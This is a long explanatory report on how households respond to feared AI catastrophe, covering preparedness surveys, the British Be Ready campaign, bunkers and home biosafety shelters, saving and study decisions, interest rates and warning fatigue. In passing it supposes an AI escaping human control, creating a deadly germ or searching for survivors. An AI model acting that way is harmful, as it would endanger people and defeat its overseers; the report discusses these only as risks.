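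Perceived effectiveness matters more consistently. In the studies Lindell and Perry reviewed, people were more likely to take a precaution if they thought it would protect them or be useful for something else. Cost, effort and skill made little detectable difference, but most of the precautions studied were cheap and easy, so the result is weak evidence about expensive ones.

The psychologist Douglas Paton reached a similar conclusion from research on earthquakes, volcanoes and wildfires in New Zealand and Australia. He argued that awareness and anxiety may start people thinking about a hazard, but that people intend to prepare only if they expect preparation to help and feel able to do it. In a 2005 study, Paton, Leigh Smith and David Johnston distinguished people who intended to prepare from people who intended to look for information, and found that intending to look for information did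 not lead to preparation. A campaign may therefore draw many people to a website without getting many of them to prepare.

Paton also found that people who imagine an earthquake flattening everything see no point in fixing a bookcase to the wall. Another New Zealand psychologist, John McClure, found that people saw damage as more preventable after reading that some buildings had collapsed while better designed ones nearby had survived. Writers on AI seldom make such distinctions, although a cyberattack would also hurt some households much more than others.

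Other people's behaviour is a cue too. Before a hurricane, seeing neighbours pack their cars can convince a family to leave. But people cannot see tins in a cupboard from the street, and few discuss them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has surveyed American households every year since 2013, and it questioned 7,604 people for the main part of its *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024). Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?* reports that in the previous year 48% had assembled or updated supplies and 37% had made a plan, but only 12% had planned with neighbours.

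In the same survey, 57% had taken at least three actions and 51% believed they were prepared, which FEMA described as a rise of nine points. Both figures are much higher than the British 13%, but the questions differ. An American who felt "prepared" might have chosen "moderately prepared" in the British survey, as a third of British respondents did. People may also count supplies they bought but forgot to maintain, such as a torch with flat batteries.

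*How Does Your Preparedness Compare?* (2020), a summary by the American home builders' association NAHB, reports that about 40% of respondents to FEMA's 2020 survey did not consider themselves prepared but intended to be. The 2024 survey again found that most people had taken some steps to prepare. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report* adds that cost and not knowing what to do were common barriers, and that few households could last more than two weeks without water or power.

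Income affects almost every step after the third. Verdant, a British think tank, calculated that three days' food and water costs about £12 at minimum and nearly £20 per adult at typical prices. It estimated that 3.1 million households had neither the income nor the savings to buy them (see London Loves Business' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*). One in three council tenants could not afford the supplies, compared with about one in twenty homeowners. A parents' climate group that wants the government to do more commissioned a YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents, in which 29% said they would find it difficult to afford to follow the official advice. This rose to 45% in households with incomes below £25,000 (see LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds*).

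People also prepare less if they think preparing is someone else's job. In the Cabinet Office survey, 82% said the national government had full or a large amount of responsibility for preparing for emergencies in their area, while 31% said the same of themselves.

### Official advice and its effects

On 22 October 2026 the British government launched Be Ready, a three-year campaign that encourages households to prepare for three days of disruption. The *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) includes:

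- three litres of drinking water per person per day
- food that needs no refrigeration or cooking
- a torch, spare batteries, blankets and warm clothes
- a battery or wind-up radio and a charged power bank
- cash in notes and coins, and copies of important documents
- medicines and a first aid kit, and baby or pet supplies if needed

It also advises people to build up supplies gradually, check them every six months and swap contact details with neighbours. Some steps are free, such as joining the register that utility companies use to find customers who need extra help in an emergency.

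The European Commission's guidelines, published on 3 November, similarly aim for people to manage without help for the first 72 hours of a crisis. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* notes that the guidelines are not binding. Each country can write its own list, according to Fakti.bg's *Citizens Should Be Prepared to Cope for 72 Hours in a Crisis*. In the United States, FEMA has long advised people to keep several days' food and water. But Lotz reported that when friends asked Vice President JD Vance whether they should stock up or build a bunker, he told them no.

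There is little good evidence that such campaigns change what people do. The British government had published household advice online since May 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), yet the share of people who felt well prepared did not change between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. This is a weak test because few people visit the advice page. Be Ready got much more attention. Ross and Wootton-Cane's *Londoners worst prepared for emergency as Britons urged to stockpile* reported a jump in sales of tinned food, torches and wind-up radios. The average cash withdrawal reached a record £106.20 on one Friday.

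Those figures come mostly from businesses that profit when people stock up. Even LINK, which runs the cash machine network, benefits when people use more cash. A true figure can still mislead if a business picks its best week or gives a percentage without the number of sales. Survival Frog's founder told Lotz that most of the shop's recent buyers were new customers, which would suggest that interest had spread beyond committed preppers, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

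A survey by the consultancy H Advisors produced less favourable results for the campaign. After the launch, 33% of Londoners and 16% of Scots said they had done nothing to prepare. There was no earlier survey for comparison, so the results don't show how many people the campaign prompted to prepare. Repeating the government's annual survey in 2027 should give a better estimate.

It is even less clear whether official advice makes people anxious. The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had delayed the campaign because it might seem a pessimistic start to his premiership, and that no minister was due to speak at its launch. The defence secretary told people to be "alert not alarmed". Nobody seems to have measured people's anxiety before and after the campaign. Witte's model gives some reason for optimism, since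 the checklist describes cheap, easy actions along with the threat. But if a government launches its advice quietly to avoid alarming people, many of them won't notice it.

### Which AI dangers a household can do something about

The same preparation can be sensible for one AI danger and useless for another.

| Danger | What a household can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Power or payment failure, for example after an AI-assisted cyberattack | Store water, food, a torch, a radio and some cash; keep account details on paper | Repair the grid or the banks |
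| Fraud by voice cloning | Agree a family password; hang up and ring the relative's usual number | Stop criminals from copying voices |
| Pandemic from an engineered germ | Keep medicines, well-fitting masks and enough food to stay at home | Develop a vaccine or control the spread elsewhere |
| Loss of human control over AI | Prepare for any outage it causes; support public measures | Protect itself against an AI able to kill everyone |

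Protection against voice cloning is almost free, so even a small risk justifies it. A power cut leaves people without light or running water in much the same way whether a storm, an engineer's mistake or an AI causes it, so a household that doubts every prediction about AI may still have good reason to store water.

The value of a three-day kit depends on how likely it is to be needed and how much difference it would make:

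expected benefit = probability × (loss without the kit − loss with the kit)

A couple might pay £40 for food and water, at Verdant's typical price, and £30 for a torch, batteries and a radio. If they eat and replace the food as part of their ordinary shopping, the kit might last five years, which works out at £14 a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have a 2% chance each year of a three-day outage, and that the outage would be £1,000 worse for them without the kit than with it.

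The expected benefit is 0.02 × £1,000 = £20 a year, so the kit is worth buying. It would break even if the yearly chance of an outage were 1.4%. If AI made serious cyberattacks more common and raised that chance to 3%, the benefit would rise to £30.

The decision should be even easier for people who expect a long power cut. In the British survey, 35% thought that a power cut of at least three days was likely or very likely to affect their area within two years. If someone really puts that chance at 50%, then over two years the kit is worth £500 to them and costs £28. If they still haven't bought one, a low estimate of the risk can't be the reason, unless they didn't quite believe the answer they gave the pollster. Better explanations are forgetfulness, the expectation that others will help, and lack of money, since a poorer couple may reasonably decide that they need the £70 for this week's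 meals.

For extinction, however, the expected benefit of the kit is zero, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. If an AI kills everyone, a couple die whether they have nine litres of water each or none, so the two losses in the brackets cancel out.

Emergency supplies can't protect a person from extinction, because if they kept anyone alive, the event would not be extinction. The chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a person's life is therefore not a budget for supplies. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this way who values their life at £2 million has an expected loss of £200,000, and a kit would not reduce it.

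### People who prepare for long disasters

Preppers plan for disruptions far longer than three days. Michael Mills did fieldwork with 39 of them across 18 American states in the 2010s. They had often heard about the disasters they feared from the news or the government, and stored supplies in case one happened. Mills thought they differed from other people more in how much they prepared than in what they feared.

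By 2026 Mills saw more people adopting "lightweight versions" of prepping, as he put it to Lotz. He told Walker that the movement had historically leaned to the right, and that some preppers became less fearful after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Their fear apparently depended partly on who was in power, since their supplies would have been just as useful after the election as before it.

The psychologist Adam Fetterman and colleagues give a less sympathetic picture. In seven studies with 1,034 people in total, published in 2019, they developed a questionnaire to measure beliefs about the need to prepare for society's collapse and about what people would be like afterwards. People who held these beliefs more strongly tended to be less agreeable and less humble, and more cynical, paranoid, conservative and inclined to believe in conspiracies. Belief in the need to prepare was also stronger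 after bad days and in connection with world political events.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Mills talked to people who had prepared, while Fetterman's team mostly measured what ordinary participants believed. A person can agree that neighbours would turn violent after a collapse without storing any water. Another may think well of their neighbours but store a month's food because they live in a hurricane zone. The correlations are averages across participants and should not be used to infer what a particular person who stores food believes.

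Wealthier people can afford to do more than store food. Fortune (2024) described a family with an underground bunker that had beds for about 25 people, two kitchens and its own energy supply. The owner said the world was not becoming safer and the family wanted to be prepared.

Some AI leaders have talked about bunkers too. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) repeated a report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing an AI generally more intelligent than humans. It also quoted Sam Altman's list of his possessions, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and potassium iodide. The list is poor evidence of what Altman expects from AI now, because he gave it in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

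The clearest examples of preparation for an AI disaster are home shelters against engineered disease. In the Business Insider article *Bracing for all-powerful AI*, Rob Price (2025) interviewed a researcher at a small AI safety laboratory, whom he called Henry. Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that within a few years AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. He feared that an advanced AI might create a deadly germ or help someone else create one.

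His design started with a ready-made tent for growing plants. A fan draws air through several high-grade filters into the tent, keeping the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so clean air blows out through any small hole instead of contaminated air leaking in. Henry expected to spend less than $10,000, including food for three years.

Ulrik Horn, a Stockholm entrepreneur, founded Fonix to sell finished shelters for $39,000. He was particularly worried that AI could speed up research on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which human immune systems might fail to recognise. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* questioned the motives of people in this market. Horn may well be sincere both in warning the public and in selling to people who are afraid. His advance orders show that a few people will pay for a shelter,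 but the price isn't evidence of how likely such a germ is.

Unlike a three-day kit, a shelter like Henry's could in principle save its owner from a disaster that killed nearly everyone else. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in the campaigning example, a $10,000 shelter breaks even for one person if it cuts their risk of death by one in a thousand. It would do that if there were a 1% chance of such a pandemic and a 10% chance that the shelter would work.

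The second number is harder to defend. The occupants would have to enter before catching the disease, keep the fan powered, manage water and waste, and keep germs out whenever they opened the door. Nobody has tested such a tent for three years during a societal collapse. It also wouldn't protect the occupants from an AI that was searching for them.

### Regaining control or avoiding politics

Supporters of household preparation think it gives people some control over their lives and also helps others. Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, argued that if people who can prepare do so, emergency services can concentrate on those who can't. James Meadway, Verdant's director, objected that the government was taking an individualised approach to a social problem. He wanted it to consider restoring the national stockpile of essential foods that Britain kept until the early 1990s.

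A stronger version of Meadway's objection is that private preparation replaces public action. A family with a full cupboard may feel that it has dealt with the danger and lose interest in making anyone else safer. Henry is one counterexample, because he worked on AI safety and gave a third of his income to organisations in the field while designing his shelter. But he is hardly typical. The debate about fallout shelters in the early 1960s is a better test because it involved a whole country.

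On 25 July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy told Americans on television that many families outside the blast and fire of a nuclear attack could survive if they had warning and shelter. He asked Congress for money to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings, and promised advice for people at home. In September, *Life* magazine told readers that 97 out of 100 people could be saved, and printed plans for family shelters alongside a letter from Kennedy.

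The claim was much too optimistic, but the idea of a shelter was based on sound physics. Nuclear explosions near the ground throw up radioactive dust, called fallout, which can drift for hundreds of miles. Thick earth or concrete blocks much of its radiation, which falls to about a hundredth of its first-hour level after two days. A basement shelter could therefore save a family far from the explosion, but it would do almost nothing for one in the middle of a targeted city.

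Critics objected to home shelters for several reasons. A simple concrete-block shelter cost about $150 and an underground room could cost well over $1,000, while many people in city flats had nowhere to put either. Some shelter owners said they would shoot neighbours who tried to get in, and a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, wrote that they would be morally entitled to use force. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that shelters would make war seem survivable, and so make the public and its leaders more willing to risk one.

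Americans talked about shelters much more than they built them. In the mid-1960s there were an estimated 200,000 home shelters, fewer than one for every 250 households. The government turned to shared shelters in public buildings, but Congress refused most of the money Kennedy later requested for them.

Protest grew during the same months. On 1 November 1961, tens of thousands of women in dozens of American cities joined a strike for peace, many of them because fallout from weapons tests was getting into their children's milk. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

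The national enthusiasm for shelters did not visibly weaken the protests, which suggests that shelters did not replace public action on a large scale. Too few families built them for the movement to have lost many supporters that way. However, the Berlin crisis and new Soviet tests encouraged both the protests and the interest in shelters, and the protests might have been larger still without the talk of shelters. The episode also gives little support to the idea that preparation restores a sense of control. Some owners built in secret because they feared what their neighbours would do in an emergency. Similarly, Henry asked Price not to use his real name, because of the stigma attached to preppers.

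The substitution argument is probably stronger for more expensive and more private preparation. A £20 box of food takes almost nothing away from a political campaign, and its owner can share it. Someone who spends $39,000 on a shelter can't give that money to an organisation working to prevent the pandemic, and a person who expects to survive alone has less reason to care whether others survive.

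The test ban treaty reduced the fallout that reached everyone's food, which no shelter owner could do. But it did not limit the number of weapons, and the historian Paul Boyer found that Americans lost interest in the nuclear danger after 1963 while the arsenals kept growing. They stopped building shelters, and most stopped protesting.

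## Saving, study and family plans when people expect a catastrophe

Some people who expect AI to transform or destroy the world soon have made changes such as giving up a pension or a degree. If they are wrong, they will lose more than a household that bought emergency supplies it never needed. Few cases are documented, and most involve people who study AI or follow it closely.

### People who changed their plans

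Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had stopped contributing to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. He found it hard to imagine the money sitting there until he was 60, when the world would look so different. But he had already contributed for a few years, and he said he might start again. Patel had never looked into opening a retirement account. Sholto Douglas, another AI researcher in the conversation, said he had not really changed his life and just worked all the time.

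Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon. They were not saving for their two children, aged 8 and 6, to attend college because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans. Not saving helped them afford an extra holiday. The article also featured Josh Clymer, a student who was likely to leave Columbia University. Everyone interviewed admitted they might be wrong. The older Korinek child will not turn 18 until about 2033, so it is too early to judge the couple's decision.

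Alice Blair told Forbes that she left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Landymore, in *AGI In the Sky*.

Of these people, only Blair gave her own death as the reason. Bricken and the Korineks expected a world in which pensions or degrees would matter less. Elon Musk went further in January 2026, saying on a podcast that people need not save for retirement in 10 or 20 years because AI and robots would end scarcity. Someone who stops saving may therefore expect abundance rather than extinction. Nearly all financial professionals advise people to save for retirement (Fortune, 2026).

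These anecdotes can't show how common such decisions are, and journalists look for striking cases. AI researchers are also unusually well paid, so if Bricken is wrong, he can probably rebuild his pension, but a care worker who followed his example might never be able to.

There is even less evidence about partners and children. In Caroline Hickman's survey of young people in ten countries, about four in ten said climate change made them hesitant to have children, though some of them may still have them. The American birth rate peaked in 1957, during the Cold War, so fear of nuclear war did not prevent a baby boom. The fear may still have put off some couples, since prosperity could have outweighed its effect on the national birth rate.

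### Saving among the wider public

No national survey seems to have asked people whether they save less because they expect AI to cause extinction. The closest evidence concerns jobs. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) compares the answers of people with jobs in surveys of about 1,300 American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

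Workers who feared losing their own job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as whether people had already been saving less. Economists would usually predict the opposite, because people who may lose their income have a reason to save while they can.

Lack of money may explain the result, since some frightened workers may want to save more but have nothing left to save. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. When Chapleau and colleagues accounted for this, the link with AI became weaker and less certain.

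The number of worried workers in the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) was also small, at just over 10% of workers in 2025, or at most about 130 people. The survey counted investing separately from saving, so a worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares might have said they would save less.

Many people cut their saving for reasons unrelated to AI. In a November 2025 survey by the insurer Allianz Life, 51% of Americans said they had stopped or reduced their retirement saving in the previous six months because of the economy, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). In its annual retirement survey, the American research institute EBRI (2026) highlighted worries that included inflation, debt, and the costs of health care and housing. A fall in saving after September 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that people expected the world to end.

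### How much a risk of catastrophe should matter

Money in a pension is useless to someone who dies in a catastrophe before spending it. If the chance of such a catastrophe is h every year, the chance of getting through t years without one is:

(1 − h)^t

Someone deciding whether to save can multiply the value of money t years away by the chance of reaching that year. Evan Hubinger estimates a risk of more than 10% over a decade. A risk of exactly 10% per decade is about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895^10 ≈ 0.9. If the risk stays the same each decade, the chance of reaching year 30 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

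Suppose a woman puts $1,000 into a fund that earns 3% a year above inflation. After 30 years it will be worth $2,427 in today's money. The table shows that amount multiplied by her chance of being alive to spend it.

| Risk over ten years | Yearly risk (h) | Chance of reaching year 30 | Average value of $1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | $2,427 |
| 10% | 1.05% | 73% | $1,769 |
| 25% | 2.8% | 42% | $1,024 |
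| 50% | 6.7% | 12.5% | $303 |

A 10% risk per decade weakens her case for saving but doesn't remove it, because it has the same effect as cutting the fund's return from 3% to 1.9%. At about 26% per decade, a dollar saved is worth no more on average than a dollar spent today. If her employer matches every dollar she saves, that break-even risk rises to about 41%.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for 30 years, but Hubinger spoke only about the next decade. If AI either kills everyone within ten years or proves safe, the saver's chance of reaching year 30 is 90%, and the average value rises to $2,185. The table also assumes that a dollar is no more useful at 70 than at 40. It may be worth more at 70 to someone who has no other savings and needs it for heating. A saver who dies an ordinary death can leave the money to her children, which would be impossible if everyone died.

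### When AI takes the job instead

The same woman may also think AI could make her unemployed, in which case her savings would be worth more to her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 30% chance that it takes her job for good and a 60% chance that her life goes on as before. If each dollar would be three times as valuable to her without a job, the average value of a dollar saved is:

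(0.1 × 0) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.5

She should save more than if she had never heard of AI, because the possibility of losing her job is a stronger reason to save than the possibility of extinction is to spend. With these invented numbers, even a 5% chance of losing her job would offset the effect of the extinction risk on her saving.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and the households that were richest when it arrived control the largest share of the automated labour. Families who expect this have another reason to save beforehand, because they may be unable to earn much later.

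Musk could be right that robots will make enough for everyone, but his advice about saving could still be bad because the robots' owners might keep most of the output. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but a household that stops saving now is betting that this will happen.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

The economist Joel Slemrod thought that people who expect a nuclear war have less reason to save. He tested this on American history in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) and found that private saving was much lower when the threat seemed greater. The version he published in 1986, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, used the Doomsday Clock as one measure of the threat. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to disaster.

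Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Inflation, taxes and pensions also changed during those decades, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of fear using one country's history. The clock reflects the judgement of a few experts, which ordinary savers may not have shared.

His later paper, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This seems too large to be the direct effect of fear. If a country saves 10% of its income and a tenth of its people stop saving altogether, the rate falls only to about 9%. For the rate to fall four points, those people would have to spend their existing savings quickly, or everyone else would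 have to become more afraid too. Some other difference between the countries may be a better explanation.

Evidence about individuals is more convincing. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. The more people feared that a nuclear war was likely, the less likely they were to be saving and the less they planned to save, even after the researchers accounted for many economic and psychological differences. But the psychological questions may have missed a general gloominess that could make people both report more fear and see less point in saving.

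Money would be useless after a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so fear of either could discourage saving. But people also think AI might take their job or make everyone rich, which could change how much they save. They didn't expect either from nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear war had a simpler connection with saving.

### Beliefs about one's own survival

People often misjudge how long they will live, which may affect their saving. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. An earlier version of the paper gave the example of a 28-year-old man who put his chance of surviving the next five years at 92.8%, when it was actually 99.4%.

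In a standard model of lifetime saving, young people with such beliefs saved 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people spent their savings 27% more slowly. The model matched real spending much better when it used people's own beliefs instead of official death rates. However, the 26% figure comes from the model, and the survey evidence shows only that beliefs and saving are correlated.

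The man in the example behaves as if he had about a 1.5% chance of dying each year, when it is really about 0.1%. His error is larger than the 1.05 percentage points a year that a 10% risk of extinction per decade would add. Someone who fully believed in that extinction risk might therefore save noticeably less, perhaps cutting their saving by about as much as he does. But many people who tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity don't treat it as a priority, so they may not act on that belief as they do on their sense of their own health.

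Heimer and colleagues traced the mistakes to the causes of death that come to mind most easily. A heavily publicised threat like AI could have the same effect on people who read about it every day, whether or not they estimate it correctly.

### What interest rates can reveal

If enough people saved less because of AI, borrowers would have to offer lenders more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise when investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to die have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be far richer. In a simple textbook version:

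real interest rate = impatience + h + (a × growth)

Here impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later for its own sake, and a measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and a equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Adding a yearly extinction risk of 1.05% raises it to about 4%, while growth of 30% a year instead raises it to 31%. Since either hope of rapid growth or fear of extinction could push the rate up, a low rate should mean that investors expect neither soon. When they first made this argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates at the time that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

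Rates have risen since. In March 2026 the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, one of the three economists, said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's expectations. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to the German article *US-Anleihen* (2026).

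Heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments is more likely than fear to have raised the 30-year interest rate. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The 30-year rate was then around 3%, and it rose by only about 0.2 percentage points over a period that included the September warnings. If all investors had begun to expect a 10% risk of catastrophe per decade, the formula implies that the rate would have risen by about one point, or about a third of a point if the danger ended after ten years.

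The formula may be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper by Maresca, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. Maresca's 2025 model had predicted substantially higher rates, so even the direction of the change in rates depends on what economists assume about who benefits.

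Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that AI's effect on saving would depend on the kind of economic growth it produced. If AI just provided more of today's goods, people might care less about having extra money later. If it invented a treatment that added 30 healthy years to life, they might save hard to afford it. Many people who fear extinction would also be reluctant to borrow and spend, because they would be ruined if the world survived.

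Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term American interest rates fell around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

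In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless wealth by about 0.1 points. If those reductions lasted, 30 releases would have lowered it by about three points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or 26% per decade, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they do not show that anyone is saving less out of fear.

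### Which decisions are hard to reverse

Financial advisers generally recommend plans that would work in several possible futures. A worker who keeps some savings and a useful skill will cope reasonably well whether AI falls short of expectations, takes her job or makes society rich. People who advise acting on short timelines reply that this wastes the years that matter most. Patel told Bricken and Douglas that if AI advances fast, the most important decisions in history may be made within about six months, and he wants to be hosting a podcast about AI when that happens.

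The two sides disagree less about choices that people can undo.

| Decision | What a person can undo | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing pension payments | Restart at any time | Recover the missed growth and employer contributions |
| Taking leave from university | Return, if the university holds the place | Recover the time |
| Moving into AI safety work | Return to the old field within a few years | Regain lost seniority easily |
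| Spending savings or borrowing heavily | Very little | Get the money back, or avoid the debt if the world survives |
| Postponing children | Change their mind while still fertile | Regain fertility lost to age |
| Having a child | Nothing | Stop being responsible for the child |

A short pause in saving costs less than people may fear. A 30-year-old who saves $5,000 a year until 65, earning 3% a year above inflation, will have about $311,000. If she skips the first three years, she will have about $270,000, or 13% less. The danger is that she never starts again, perhaps because she sees each new AI model as further evidence that the end is near.

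Fear of dying before graduation is a weak reason to drop out of university unless the risk is very high. If the risk of death is 10% per decade, a student has a 96% chance of surviving a four-year degree. The risk would have to exceed 82% per decade for death to be more likely than graduation. A student may have better reasons to leave, such as an offer of work that could reduce the danger, or doubt that employers will still want the degree. A student who takes the job on a leave of absence can test either belief without giving up their place.

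The formula doesn't work well for decisions about having children. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade, a child born now would have an 83% chance of reaching 18 without one. But parents disagree about whether a shorter life would have been worth starting, and the value of a childhood doesn't depend on living to retirement. A woman's age matters more than the exact probability. A woman of 28 who expects to know much more about AI in five years can usually wait that long and still have children, while a woman of 38 who waits may lose the choice.

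## What repeated warnings and missed predictions do to trust

Anyone who stopped saving money because of an AI forecast will eventually see whether its date was right. Most people risk nothing on such forecasts, but they may remember the date, and that can affect how they respond to the next warning.

Repeated warnings can lose their effect in three ways. After false alarms, people may stop believing new warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may still believe the warnings but hardly notice them, which psychologists call habituation. Or they may become so tired of the subject that they avoid hearing about it. Habituation and fatigue can happen even when the warnings are correct.

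Officials often confuse people who no longer believe warnings with people who can no longer bear to hear them. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025), for example, uses "warning fatigue" to mean the loss of credibility that false alarms cause. A more accurate siren could reduce that loss, but it would not help a resident who can't bear the sound.

One person can also experience several of these effects at once, for example by losing trust in an alarm without getting used to it. In Carnation, a town in Washington State below a dam, the flood siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that the sound still gave her a rush of panic, but she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She also leaves town every Wednesday.

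### False alarms

In classic experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of a painful electric shock, cancelled it and later warned them again. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the second threat. But these experiments measured fear, and a less frightened person may still take shelter.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornado deaths in parts of the United States with more and fewer false alarms between 1986 and 2004. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area during the warning. Expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. However, Simmons and Sutter had no record of whether the people who died had heard a warning and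 ignored it.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done during it. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and respondents' ratings did not predict what they did. People may have learned from experience without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

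Other researchers have found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, in which the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the mistakes. Trainor and colleagues also cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found little or no cry-wolf effect.

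A better explanation for these differences is what people see after the warning. The effort of responding can't explain them, since evacuating before a hurricane takes far more effort than going down to a basement. A hurricane that turns away is on television for days, so an evacuee can regard it as a near miss. A tornado warning often ends with nothing visible and no explanation. Some of Trainor's respondents thought a warning could be justified even if no tornado came, while others blamed the forecasters.

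LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested two possible remedies: issuing fewer warnings and stating the probability. LeClerc (2014) gives the fullest account in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which analysed the decisions of 354 students who each managed road maintenance for 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to do so on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

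A computer advised most of the students when to salt. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salt, and also told some students the chance of freezing. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

| Computer advises salt at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
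| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Overall, trust rose a little as false alarms became rarer, but students followed the advice most closely at the 20% and 30% levels. Reducing false alarms also meant missing more freezing nights. Among students who received only advice, raising the level from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At the 20% level, also giving students the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. Even at the level with the fewest false alarms, more than half the computer's warnings were wrong, so the experiment can't show how one false alarm affects trust in a normally reliable source.

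Unlike a tornado warning or the Hawaii missile alert, a warning about AI rarely has a clear end. The closest equivalent to a false alarm is a forecast whose date passes without the predicted event happening.

### Habituation and exhaustion

People can respond less and less to warnings even when the warnings remain accurate. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts that a smartphone app sent to civilians. According to an earlier version, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, people moved quickly to shelter, but less so as time passed. Neither the accuracy of the alerts nor sensible changes in how people sheltered could explain the decline. The researchers estimated that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8–15% of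 the civilian casualties in later periods.

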